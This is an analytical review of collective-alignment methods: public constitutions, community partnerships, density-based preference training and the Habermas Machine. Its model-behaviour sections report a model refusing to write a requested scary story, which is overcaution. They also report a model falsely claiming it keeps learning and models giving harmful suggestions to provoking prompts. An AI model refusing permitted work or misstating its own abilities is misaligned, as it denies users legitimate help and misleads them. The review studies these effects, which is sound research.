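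To test the reward, mental health experts rated how well 65 chatbot replies served the goals. The reward's correlation with their ratings was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Giving every rule the same weight lowered this only to 0.83, so the judgments about how much each rule helps made almost no difference. The test shows that GPT-4o can apply the rules and reach verdicts similar to the experts', but it did not measure whether users would be better off, and the researchers did not train a model with the reward. Only the experts held a live conversation, while members of the public exchanged written statements and votes.

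### Principles from written reasons

If people have already written down their reasons, a developer can extract principles without bringing anyone together. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, call their version of this Grounded Constitutional AI. In their example of why reasons matter, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase this in English, and a longer one asks what the two odd words mean. An annotator chose the longer reply and wrote that the shorter one sounded dismissive. Without that reason, a model might learn from the choice that people like detail.

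The method draws on annotators' reasons for their choices in the HelpSteer2 dataset and on statements by PRISM participants about how AI should behave in general. A language model rewrites each text as one or more candidate principles. Software groups candidates with similar meanings, and the language model summarises the most typical ones in each group. The developers select five principles from each source. For HelpSteer2, they favour principles that best predict which answers annotators chose, and for PRISM, groups whose candidates are most alike in meaning, as a rough substitute for consensus.

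This last step doesn't measure how many people hold a view. An idea that ten people express in almost the same words can outrank one that a hundred people express in many different ways. The method tries to represent distinct groups of values among the PRISM statements, but it sets the number of groups so that each covers at least three statements. A view that only one person expressed is therefore likely to be lost in a broader principle. The reasons people give may also be unreliable, since Wu's annotators readily justified choices they had not made.

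Bell and colleagues compared their ten principles with an older list of ten that a language model had inferred from the HelpSteer2 choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred the new one for their own use. But when 50 other people rated principles from the two lists one at a time, the older list scored slightly higher on all nine questions, though most of the differences could have been due to chance. People seem to have valued the combination of topics more than any single principle. Many of those who preferred the new list mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, which come up much more often in the PRISM statements than in the HelpSteer2 reasons. The comparison can't show how much the reasons contributed, because the older list used neither the reasons nor the PRISM statements.

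Bell and colleagues also trained a model on each list, starting from the same version of Mistral-7B. The two models did almost equally well on standard tests of knowledge (62.4 and 62.1 per cent correct) and social bias (42.3 and 42.7 per cent). But on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, 11 per cent of the answers from the model trained on the new list contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37 per cent of those from the other model. So the choice of principles can substantially change a model's behaviour in ways that standard tests don't detect. Bell and colleagues regard their list only as a set of candidates, which the people concerned should still discuss and ratify.

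### Standing partners or a record of past behaviour

These projects mostly collect people's views once, but a community may change its mind after using a model for a while. *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that researchers form lasting partnerships with online communities that already debate their own rules. A group needs a shared identity and norms to qualify, which excludes ChatGPT's users as a whole.

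Researchers would start with the community's existing rules and guides, so that members don't have to explain the basics. They would then raise difficult cases in the threads where members normally discuss how to run the community. When a model makes mistakes, members may notice gaps in their guidelines and revise them. Researchers can then use the revised guidelines to update the model. Zent and colleagues call this process "collective meaning cascades", a term from *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), a case study of a Wikipedia community that developed AI models with researchers.

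In a hypothetical example, a mental health forum has a moderation model that removes too many honest accounts of past struggles. Members disagree about which topics are harmful, but agree to put a warning on posts about the past and to remove posts that encourage harm now. The researchers add a model that distinguishes past from present. Ordinary labels of "harmful" or "harmless" would not have led them to this solution.

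The proposal is a position paper without experiments. Zent and colleagues acknowledge that members who rarely post may stay silent in these discussions too. They also say it is unclear how a general-purpose model could combine one community's written principles with another's examples. They want communities to be able to refuse. In 2025, the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people invite others to challenge their opinions, discovered that researchers had posted AI-generated comments there without permission.

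*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) infers a community's norms from the replies it already accepts, without any discussion. Gerard and Volkova argue that many communities cannot organise annotation, and that asking members of an eating disorder support group to rate harmful replies could distress them.

Their method represents each reply as a point in space, with similar replies close together. For a new prompt, it finds the 150 most similar earlier conversations and measures how densely the accepted replies cluster around each candidate answer. Each accepted reply adds an amount that shrinks with its distance d from the candidate:

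density = average of e^(−d²/2σ²)

σ sets how quickly the influence of a reply fades. The candidate in the denser region becomes the winner of a preference pair, and DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

On seven Reddit forums, density correctly predicted which reply had more support from voters 57 to 72 per cent of the time, compared with 65 to 80 per cent for a reward model trained on the votes. Gerard and Volkova then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model for eating disorder support groups and for Russian-language groups that document a conflict. In 54 to 58 per cent of comparisons, language models acting as judges chose its replies over those of a model trained only to imitate the community's posts. The method clearly captures something about how a community writes, but its advantage over imitation is small.

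In the Wikipedia study, the system trained on past behaviour did worse by the editors' own judgments, which is a reason for caution. The Reddit test can't detect this problem because its standard is votes, which are also behaviour. Gerard and Volkova warn that acceptance is not endorsement, that people who left or never posted have no influence, and that the method would reproduce a community's harmful norms. They advise against using it across a whole platform.

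Ranking replies by density also disadvantages minority opinions in particular. Suppose 135 of the 150 accepted replies give one kind of advice and 15 give another, and the two clusters are equally compact and far from each other. A typical reply from the larger cluster then has nine times the density of one from the smaller cluster, so it wins every comparison between them. With ordinary ratings, a 10 per cent minority would still win about a tenth of those comparisons, but here it wins none, even though the community accepted its replies.

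## What changed when a model was trained on principles from the public?

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, tested how much it matters who writes a chatbot's constitution. They trained two models in the same way, one on principles that members of the public had written and voted on and the other on Anthropic's own. Huang and colleagues believe no earlier language model had been fine-tuned on collectively sourced principles. Both models had the same size and design as Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model from 2023, so the results describe chatbots that are more than three years old.

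### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The 1,002 participants were a cross-section of US adults, but they had to report having discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and having read a news article about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having read about it and discussed it. The sample therefore represents adults who were already following the subject.

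The researchers used a web page to ask participants to help pick rules for an AI chatbot. They supplied 21 seed statements as examples, seven of them taken from ideas in Anthropic's constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each.

The researchers then kept only 275 statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, and statements that were irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because a constitution cannot give a chatbot the means to do so. They reworded other statements so they could keep them. With 38 votes each, participants judged at most about one in seven of the remaining statements and never saw most of what others had proposed.

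Huang and colleagues ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas. They had also counted 95 in Anthropic's constitution, and wanted the two lists to be similar in length so that the training method would work without changes. Three people then merged overlapping statements, such as three about people with disabilities. Finally, the researchers turned the results into 75 principles, each written as an instruction for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

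An answer can break the rule "The AI should tell the truth", but once the rule is reworded as an instruction to choose the more truthful of two answers, one is chosen even when both are false. Merging similar statements also removes any sign of how much people cared about an idea. Constitutional AI picks principles at random, so the principle on disability counts for as much as "Choose the response that is least scary" or "Choose the response that is more convenient". Anthropic's constitution repeats some ideas, but Huang and colleagues decided against repetition, since people may have submitted similar ideas only because they had not seen the earlier ones.

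### How group-aware consensus works

Polis starts by finding groups of people who vote alike. It uses principal components analysis, a method that finds the main lines along which votes differ, to place every participant on a two-dimensional map. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into groups. Here it found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants reported elsewhere in the article.)

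The score for a statement s is the product of the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

The consensus score for an idea runs from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees with it, to 1, when everybody in every group does. The average score was 0.64 and the median was 0.70. Selecting the top 95 ideas set the cut-off at 0.723. The table shows some invented cases.

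| Agreement in each group | Score | Result at 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 0.72 | Fails |
| 90%, 81% | 0.73 | Passes |
| 45%, 95% | 0.43 | Fails |
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.73 | Passes |
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.66 | Fails |

Under this score, either group can block a statement, because even if one group agrees unanimously, the statement fails unless at least 72.3 per cent of the other group agrees. A "pass" vote also counts against a statement, since only agreement enters the formula.

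A veto protects a group from rules it dislikes but does not help it get a rule that only it needs. Suppose 95 per cent of the smaller group supports a statement and 45 per cent of the larger group agrees, perhaps because many others in the larger group don't see the point and vote "pass". With groups of 386 and 708, about 63 per cent of all participants support the statement. It would win a simple majority vote, but its score is only 0.43, so the rule the smaller group needs is left out.

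A principle that addresses a need few people have can still pass if the rest endorse it, as the one on disability shows. But none of the 75 principles matches the broader seed statement "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", or the seed statements about correcting historical injustices and supporting democracy. Huang and colleagues had tagged all three statements as potentially controversial.

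Another weakness is that the result depends on the number of groups. In the last two rows of the table, nine in ten people agree in every group, but the statement passes with three groups and fails with four. In the actual study, more groups would also have lowered the cut-off, because it depended on the number of ideas and not on a fixed standard. But a later project that copied the 0.723 cut-off would be stricter the more groups its software found. Taking the square root of the score for two groups, the cube root for three, and so on would solve this.

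The scores are also imprecise. If participants spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each statement received about 139 votes, only 49 of them from the smaller group. A statement that 85 per cent of each group would support scores about 0.72, but chance differences in who saw it would typically shift that score by 0.05 in either direction. Since the median score was 0.70, many statements were probably close enough to the cutoff for chance to affect which side they fell on.

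*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) raises the more basic objections that the process offers no formal guarantees and does not draw on established results from social choice theory. It suggests treating the choice of a constitution as a multi-winner election, in which values are the candidates and the constitution is the elected committee. Under a proportional standard for such elections, a group with 35 per cent of the participants could expect to fill about a third of the places with its own ideas. Group-aware consensus lets such a group block ideas but gives it no places to fill.

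*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. This is not quite fair, because the method can reject a statement with 63 per cent support. But the objection does apply to anyone outside a large bloc of like-minded voters, since a few dissenters in a group of 708 hardly affect the score.

### What the public asked for

Huang and colleagues estimate that the public's constitution and Anthropic's share about half their concepts. The public's puts more weight on objectivity and impartiality, with several principles favoring balanced information and facts over opinion. It also favors clear, concise answers. More than half of its principles encourage good behavior, while Anthropic's focus more on avoiding bad behavior. Participants seem to have written their own principles, apart from one that resembles Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, whereas Anthropic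 borrowed from existing documents.

In the study by Bergman and colleagues, the dialogues might have prompted the demand for impartiality. Participants in the Polis vote also wanted impartial answers, and they saw no dialogues, although one seed statement asked for balance on controversial political issues. This wish is therefore probably widespread, and neither the dialogues nor membership of a marginalised group is needed to explain it.

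The public's list also omits some of the precautions in Anthropic's. It has no principle against giving medical, legal or financial advice, even though a seed statement had proposed something similar, and no principle that mentions suitability for children.

Participants largely agreed with each other. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares of participants who agreed and disagreed with a statement. The median was 0.25, the score a statement would get if 80 per cent agreed, 5 per cent disagreed and the rest passed. They conclude that people across partisan divides share common ground on governing AI. Some of this agreement surely comes from the generality of the statements, since few people would vote against a statement that a chatbot should be fair or kind. Huang and colleagues also note that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how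 to apply it.

### What changed in the model's answers

The comparison was well controlled because the two models differed only in their constitutions. Both used the same raw text, human feedback on helpfulness, training prompts, number of training steps and random seed. Claude Instant 1.2 had product features that the other two lacked, so Huang and colleagues included it mainly to check that their training had worked.

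| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| "Harmfulness" (Elo score) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The public's principles did not make the model noticeably less capable. The Elo scores come from paid raters in the United States, who chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply at each turn, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The difference between two models' Elo scores predicts how often raters would prefer one to the other. The 2-point difference in helpfulness is well within the margin of error. The 22-point difference on the other measure means that raters would choose one model over the other about 53% of the time.

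That difference probably means that raters found the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, though it was only just statistically significant. The article is inconsistent about what was measured. Its table uses the label "harmfulness", which would make this model the more harmful one. The text uses "harmlessness" throughout, so that is probably the correct name, but it also interprets the result as a difference in helpfulness.

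#### Social bias

The clearest difference was on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. A question might mention an older and a younger person, then ask which one is bad with computers. A biased model picks the older person although the text gives no grounds for it. The model trained on the public's principles had lower bias scores than the one trained on Anthropic's principles in all nine categories tested. The gap was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's principle on that subject. The public's model also had lower bias scores than Claude Instant 1.2 in six of the nine categories.

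All nine scores improved, but the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so they could not measure how much the scores vary between training runs. The public's principles also discourage answers without "high confidence", and a model that often replies that it cannot tell will do well on questions where that is the correct answer.

Later evidence shows that a fairer-sounding constitution does not always lower BBQ scores. Bell and colleagues trained two models on different constitutions, and the models' bias scores were almost identical, at 0.063 and 0.061, on questions with too little information to answer. But on provocative prompts, 6 per cent of one model's answers contained discriminatory content, while the model whose constitution stressed fairness produced none. BBQ scores can therefore fail to reflect a difference that matters to users, and a change in the scores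 may not be noticeable in ordinary conversation.

#### Political opinions

Huang and colleagues also tested both models on OpinionQA, a set of questions from US opinion surveys, and compared their answers with those of Americans ranging from very conservative to very liberal. Neither constitution moved the model towards one political side. But the model trained on the public's principles matched every group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model did.

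Training on a constitution written by Americans made a model less representative of American opinion. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion, which people answering a survey seldom do. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't hold their political views. Comparing a model's opinions with the public's is therefore a poor test of whether it behaves as the public wants.

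#### Refusals

The model trained on the public's principles was more forthcoming than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution on questions that evidence can settle. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why the evidence shows that the landings happened, while the other model replied that it had no view on such controversial claims. Both models declined to give their own judgment on climate change, but the public model reported the scientific consensus. It also said that dogfights should be banned, while the other model avoided the subject.

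The public's principles sometimes made the model more restrictive. For example, it refused to tell a very scary story about death, while the other model began one about a girl alone at home. The refusal was in keeping with the principle of choosing the least scary response.

One of the examples shows how a principle can backfire. Asked whether it could learn new things, the model trained on the public's principles answered "Absolutely!" and said it was always learning. The other model correctly explained that its knowledge did not change after training. The public's list includes the principle "Choose the response that most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". Whoever proposed it may have wanted the chatbot to improve over time, but no constitution can make it do that. Training can, however, reward an answer that sounds as if the chatbot is learning, even if that makes the answer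 less truthful. The moderators had removed the statement about reporting crimes for a similar reason but kept this one.

These examples don't show how common the differences are, because two of the researchers wrote prompts to draw out different answers from the two models, and the article describes the patterns without counting them.

### What the experiment could not show

The experiment shows that changing the constitution changes the model. Participants voted on one another's statements but never conversed, so the change can't be attributed to discussion. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting people deliberate could produce a more considered public view.

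The researchers also did not compare the results with those from principles that people had written alone. The two constitutions differed in who wrote them, how the researchers selected them, how repetitive they were and how positively they were worded. Any of these differences could explain the lower bias scores. To isolate the effect of the process, researchers would need at least three more constitutions from the same population: one from statements that people wrote without seeing anyone else's, one from statements they voted on, and one from statements they had discussed. The constitutions would need to have the same length and style, and each would need several training runs. Bell and colleagues trained a model on views that people had written individually, but they used a different model and trained it differently, so their results cannot provide this comparison.

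Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the model followed its principles. They asked it about some of them, but a model can agree with a principle without following it. When they presented the principle that it should not give information without high confidence, the model said it agreed, but added that withholding information because of lower confidence "could limit transparency", which is closer to an objection.

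In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later measured adherence to each principle separately, although they used Anthropic's constitution rather than the public's. They trained a version of Llama-3-8B on the constitution's 58 principles, then had the trained and original models answer 300 prompts. Another copy of Llama-3-8B judged which answer better fitted each principle. Across all the principles, it preferred the trained model's answers 45.5 per cent of the time, slightly below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

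The trained model generally did well on principles that forbid something specific and badly on those that encourage something abstract. It won about 63 per cent of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62 per cent on not posing as a medical authority, but only 26 per cent on friendliness and 25 per cent on putting humanity first. The public's constitution consists largely of principles of the abstract kind, including one that favours the friendliest response.

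People's own choices showed the opposite pattern. When the researchers used one principle at a time to choose between two answers that people had compared, positively worded principles had 27 per cent higher odds of matching the person's choice. Principles against giving financial or medical advice matched it only 51 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 58 per cent, which fits their absence from the public's list. A model may therefore have the most trouble learning the kind of principle that best describes what people like.

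This result may not carry over to the models of 2023, since Kyrychenko and colleagues used a simpler training method and a small model as the judge. The training prompts may also be part of the problem. Kyrychenko and colleagues took theirs from a dataset about harmful requests, and Huang and colleagues also trained both models by comparing answers to one set of harmful prompts. A principle about accessibility or creativity rarely gives a reason to prefer one reply over another when someone wants help with a crime. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have been better.

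### Community Models

The Collective Intelligence Project later adapted the method for groups that want their own constitution. According to its *Community Models*, members propose principles and vote on them in Polis, and the principles to keep are selected by group-aware consensus. Each time a user asks something, the system compares the question with the constitution, drafts a reply, checks the draft against the principles and revises it before the user sees it. Because this requires no retraining, it is much cheaper, and a community can change its constitution without building a new model.

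One of the groups was the Second Life Project, whose members are returning to society after long prison sentences. Therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what their clients tell them, so the usual advice to talk to a therapist can put a member at risk. The group wanted its chatbot to take this into account and to send people to a lawyer before a parole officer. A statement to this effect had broad support within the group, but in a national vote many people would probably have skipped it because they knew nothing about parole, and it would have failed like the 45 and 95 per cent case in the table.

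Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted a model that could work in Sinhala, Tamil and English and explain technical ideas with local examples. Nigerian influencers wanted one that would warn them about ethical problems and recommend local solutions before suggesting outside help. Developers can use a constitution to instruct a chatbot to use local examples, but they can't make a model fluent in Sinhala that way.

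All three communities finished their constitutions and got a working chatbot, but hardly used it. One reason, according to the Collective Intelligence Project, is that a person working alone can tell an ordinary chatbot what they want, so a shared constitution adds little. Another is that groups tended to begin with abstract values such as fairness, which are easy to agree on, before they had identified what existing models got wrong. The organisation now thinks the approach suits systems that people cannot adjust for themselves, such as a school district's AI tutor or a hospital's triage tool.

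Its account does not compare a community's chatbot with the same model without the constitution, but it recommends such side-by-side demonstrations as a next step. We therefore don't know whether the Second Life chatbot gave safer advice than an ordinary one would have. Some other entries in the project's *Community Model Library* look like trials of the software. One group gave its goal as "Learning about community models!", and another model is aligned to quotations from the film director Werner Herzog.

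### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No developer appears to have trained a model on input from deliberation in 2025 or 2026 and published how this changed the model's answers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that efforts to democratise alignment do not seem to have been "meaningfully adopted", although the major companies have explored them. The public's 75 principles are now used mainly in research. Sana and colleagues, for instance, used them to judge models trained on the ratings of a demographically balanced panel.

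The closest thing to a large-scale successor is Apertus, an open Swiss model with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. According to *Apertus* (2025), its developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, drawing on national traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building and direct democracy. In alignment training, they used the charter only for controversial subjects. They gave another language model the whole charter, had it score candidate answers from 1 to 9, and trained Apertus towards the high-scoring ones. For other subjects, they used an existing reward model. Their recommended system prompt for a general-purpose chatbot also includes a summary of the charter, so the charter can influence answers on any subject.

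After writing the charter, the developers asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. They reported average agreement of 97.3 per cent excluding neutral answers, which falls to about 91 per cent when those answers are included. The article against giving licensed professional advice had the lowest support, at 92.6 per cent excluding neutral answers. The American public's list lacks this kind of caution. Respondents could approve or reject the articles but could not propose anything, and articles about clear answers and respect for people are easy to agree with. The Swiss AI Initiative, which developed the model, plans to open the charter to public revision.

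In Finland, people did talk to each other first. *Participatory AI development model* (Hantula, Härkönen and Aalto, 2026) describes a citizens' dialogue on AI in public services. The innovation fund Sitra published the dialogue together with a technical rulebook for guiding a language model. Sitra presents the rulebook and the documented process as the results, for other European countries to use.

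A Danish proposal goes further and would keep a national constitution open to revision indefinitely, but it has only been simulated so far. Beltoft and colleagues modelled 1,000 citizens who submitted 20 proposals per round to a committee of 50, which could handle 20 items per round, including objections to earlier decisions. Even when every citizen acted in good faith, an average of 465 items were still waiting after 100 rounds, and nearly a quarter of the harmless proposals had not been added to the constitution.

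## What do models trained on group discussions show about minority opinions?

Google DeepMind's work on group statements provides some of the most detailed measurements of how a model treats minority opinions. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, gives an example in which three people in the UK considered whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One said yes, because fast driving causes pollution, wastes fuel and kills people. Another thought the limits were mainly fine. The third wanted to keep the higher limits but reduce some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas. The model's statement for the group said that speed limits are "currently appropriate", that they need stricter enforcement near places such as schools, and that people should learn how speeding affects fuel use and pollution.

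This statement includes some of the reasons given by the person who wanted lower limits, but not their conclusion. It also leaves out the third person's wish for lower limits in built-up areas. A statement can therefore include a minority's reasons without its position, and most of the later measurements track only the position.

### A separate prediction for each member

Bakker and colleagues wrote 152 questions by hand, had the Chinchilla model generate thousands more, and removed those likely to attract extremist or discriminatory comments. Groups of four or five people rated draft statements for agreement and quality on seven-point scales. The researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla on the drafts rated highly for quality, but did not select for agreement because they wanted the model to keep producing a range of positions.

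Their reward model takes in a question, a draft and one person's written opinion, and predicts how far that person would agree with the draft. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it gives the developer a separate score for each member, and the developer must decide how to combine them. Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

W = [(1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of members, u_i is member i's predicted agreement, and α sets how much inequality matters. With α at 0, W is the average. As α grows, the least satisfied member counts for more, and in the limit only that member counts. Suppose four members would give a draft 7 and the fifth would give it 2, while all five would give a blander draft 5. The divisive draft has the higher average, 6 to 5, but the bland one has the higher lowest score, 5 to 2, so it wins if only the least satisfied member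 counts.

The choice of formula made no reliable difference to the average rating or the lowest one. Bakker and colleagues point out that selecting drafts by the average already raised the lowest rating compared with simpler models. The 16 drafts may also have been too similar for the formulas to select different ones. A rule meant to favour dissenters may therefore do little for them if the model produces no draft they would much prefer.

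About half of the rounds began with members on opposite sides. In 41 per cent of these, the model produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. Members whose opinions the researchers secretly left out agreed with the statements only 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale, and they rated the statements' quality almost the same. Much of the statements' appeal therefore did not depend on any one person's contribution.

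### How the Habermas Machine works

The later system comes from Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*. It adds written critiques and replaces the welfare formula with a ranked vote. Groups usually have five members, and a round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
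2. A fine-tuned Chinchilla model writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller reward model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A simulated vote on these predicted rankings selects one candidate. The system repeats the process to produce several statements for the group.
5. The members rate and rank these statements themselves, and a real vote selects the winner.
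6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the group votes again.
7. Members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Both votes use the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. A statement that beats all the others wins. If the majorities form a cycle, as they did for Ana, Ben and Cleo, the method compares the strength of chains of victories.

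The researchers chose the Schulze method because near-duplicates cannot split the vote. Suppose three members of a five-person group each favour a different one of three almost identical drafts, but prefer any of those drafts to a rival statement, while the other two members prefer the rival. If each person had a single vote, the rival would win with two votes, because each draft would get only one. Under Schulze, each draft beats the rival by three to two. This is useful when a model produces many similar candidates, but in this example it protects the majority.

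### Did the statements help people agree?

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. Each mediator was a randomly chosen member of the group, not a professional, who received training and the promise of a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. The others preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The system's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

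Critiques also helped. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of choices. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system ignored them for some statements. Members ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

The discussions also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question, and this gap rose by about eight percentage points on average. If one member of the minority changes sides in a group split three to two, the gap rises from 20 points to 60, so the average rise is equivalent to one such change in every five groups.

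Agreement did not change among 372 people who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. Tessler and colleagues conclude that mediation had an effect beyond exposure to other views. However, these people could not reply to each other, so the experiment does not show whether the machine works better than a conversation. The effect also may not require AI, since an exploratory analysis found that views converged similarly when the human mediator had written the preferred statement.

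### How much weight did minorities get?

Members disagreed at the start of 803 of the 1,047 rounds in the main experiments. The minority was whoever took the less popular side in the group, usually one or two people. Their view might well have been the majority view in the country, and they did not necessarily belong to a marginalised group.

To estimate the minority's influence on a group statement, Tessler and colleagues used a sentence encoder, a program that converts text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The researchers encoded a plain "yes" and a plain "no" to each question and treated the line between them as a scale of positions. They placed every opinion and group statement on this scale, then calculated which mix of the members' positions best matched the statement's position. The minority's weight is its share of that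 mix.

Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If these weights are treated as positions between the two sides, revision moved the statement toward the minority by 7 per cent of the distance between them. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision includes concessions.

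These weights imperfectly measure where a statement falls on a yes-or-no question. The positions of people's written opinions correlated at 0.64 with their own ratings, so one explains 41 per cent of the variation in the other. The scale also leaves out most of the reasoning. In the speed limit example, the dissenter's point about pollution might barely affect the statement's position, although it is the clearest trace of what that person wrote.

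The measure can also exaggerate a minority's influence. A statement that road safety matters to everyone might be scored halfway between yes and no, which would imply a minority weight of 0.5 even if the statement contained nothing the minority had written. And since 0.36 is an average, some groups' statements may have left out the minority's views altogether.

A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than those of human mediators, but saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view. The experiment with human mediators had no critique stage, so the panel did not judge the statements revised after critique, in which the minority's view had more weight.

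### Which way did people move?

Participants moved towards the majority view, even though the revised statements moved towards the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. If people had changed sides at random, the minority would have grown more often than the majority, because majorities have more members who could switch.

The majority may have had better arguments, or dissenters may have given way once they learned where the others stood. Tessler and colleagues found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far it moved towards the majority, which is some evidence that simple repetition was not the cause. But a dissenter could learn what the rest of the group thinks from a single statement that begins "We believe".

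Minority views sometimes gained majority support. The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, in which every group discussed the same nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Support for encouraging national pride rose from 42 to 57 per cent, though the evidence for this shift was weaker.

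Opinion moved in a consistent direction across groups on five of the nine questions. If each group had created its own preferences, the movements should have varied more. But the same model mediated every group, so a bias in it could have pushed them all the same way. The researchers found no sign that the model's leanings predicted people's changes of mind. Participants gave their final ratings at the end of each session, so it is unclear whether the changes lasted.

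### From group statements to chatbot answers

The minority weight of 0.36 in the Habermas Machine's group statements does not indicate how often a chatbot would give an answer that a minority prefers. The Habermas Machine writes about UK politics for a few known people, using their written opinions, whereas a chatbot answers strangers' questions about anything from laptops to grief, usually without a group's opinions to work with.

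A developer could still borrow parts of the method, though neither DeepMind paper tests these uses. A group could write a statement about how a chatbot should respond to someone who is grieving, and the developer could add it to a constitution. The model might follow it poorly, as Kyrychenko and colleagues found with abstract principles. The developer could also give a chatbot's reward model each rater's written opinion, which would keep opposing preferences separate until a vote. But if 70 per cent of raters favour the secular reply and 30 per cent the religious one, the secular reply wins unless the candidate replies include a compromise that more people prefer.

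### Is it deliberation, and what does agreement mean?

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. The experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect those they disagreed with, so the machine may have produced a compromise in wording without changing the underlying conflict. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. Like Polis, the process counts as deliberation only in a loose sense, because a member's reasons reach the others only if the model includes them.

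Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses nonverbal cues and the chance to build relationships, but argue that it avoids some problems of meeting in person, such as unequal contributions and the wish to say what others approve of. They recommend using the machine within a larger process with carefully selected participants, because it cannot check facts or keep a discussion on topic.

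Letting an AI speak for dissenters can have drawbacks. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which junior members of a group sent private messages to an AI, which reworded and posted them along with its own counterarguments. The juniors wrote more but felt less safe and less influential. In interviews, they said they felt less ownership of the reworded messages, and seniors often discounted what the AI posted. Participants in the Habermas Machine have more control because they vote on the result, but their views also appear only in a model's words.

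In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe (2025) questions the nature of the agreement and whether the process is morally inclusive. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe several views, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. This defence is reasonable, but it makes endorsement harder to interpret, because a dissenter who approves of a statement may have changed their mind, accepted defeat or found the wording too vague to oppose.

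For this reason, Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, calls the result "underdetermined" rather than wrong, and proposes using the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank the policy options before and after a discussion. For each pair of people, the researcher calculates how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings do:

DRI = 1 − 2 × average |r_considerations − r_options|

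The index is 1 if the two correlations are equal for every pair, and 0 if they are 0.8 and 0.3 for every pair. A group that disagrees about what to do can still score highly if people who see the issue differently rank the options differently to the same degree. If the index rose after participants used the Habermas Machine, that would suggest they had connected their reasons to their preferences, which approval of a statement cannot show.

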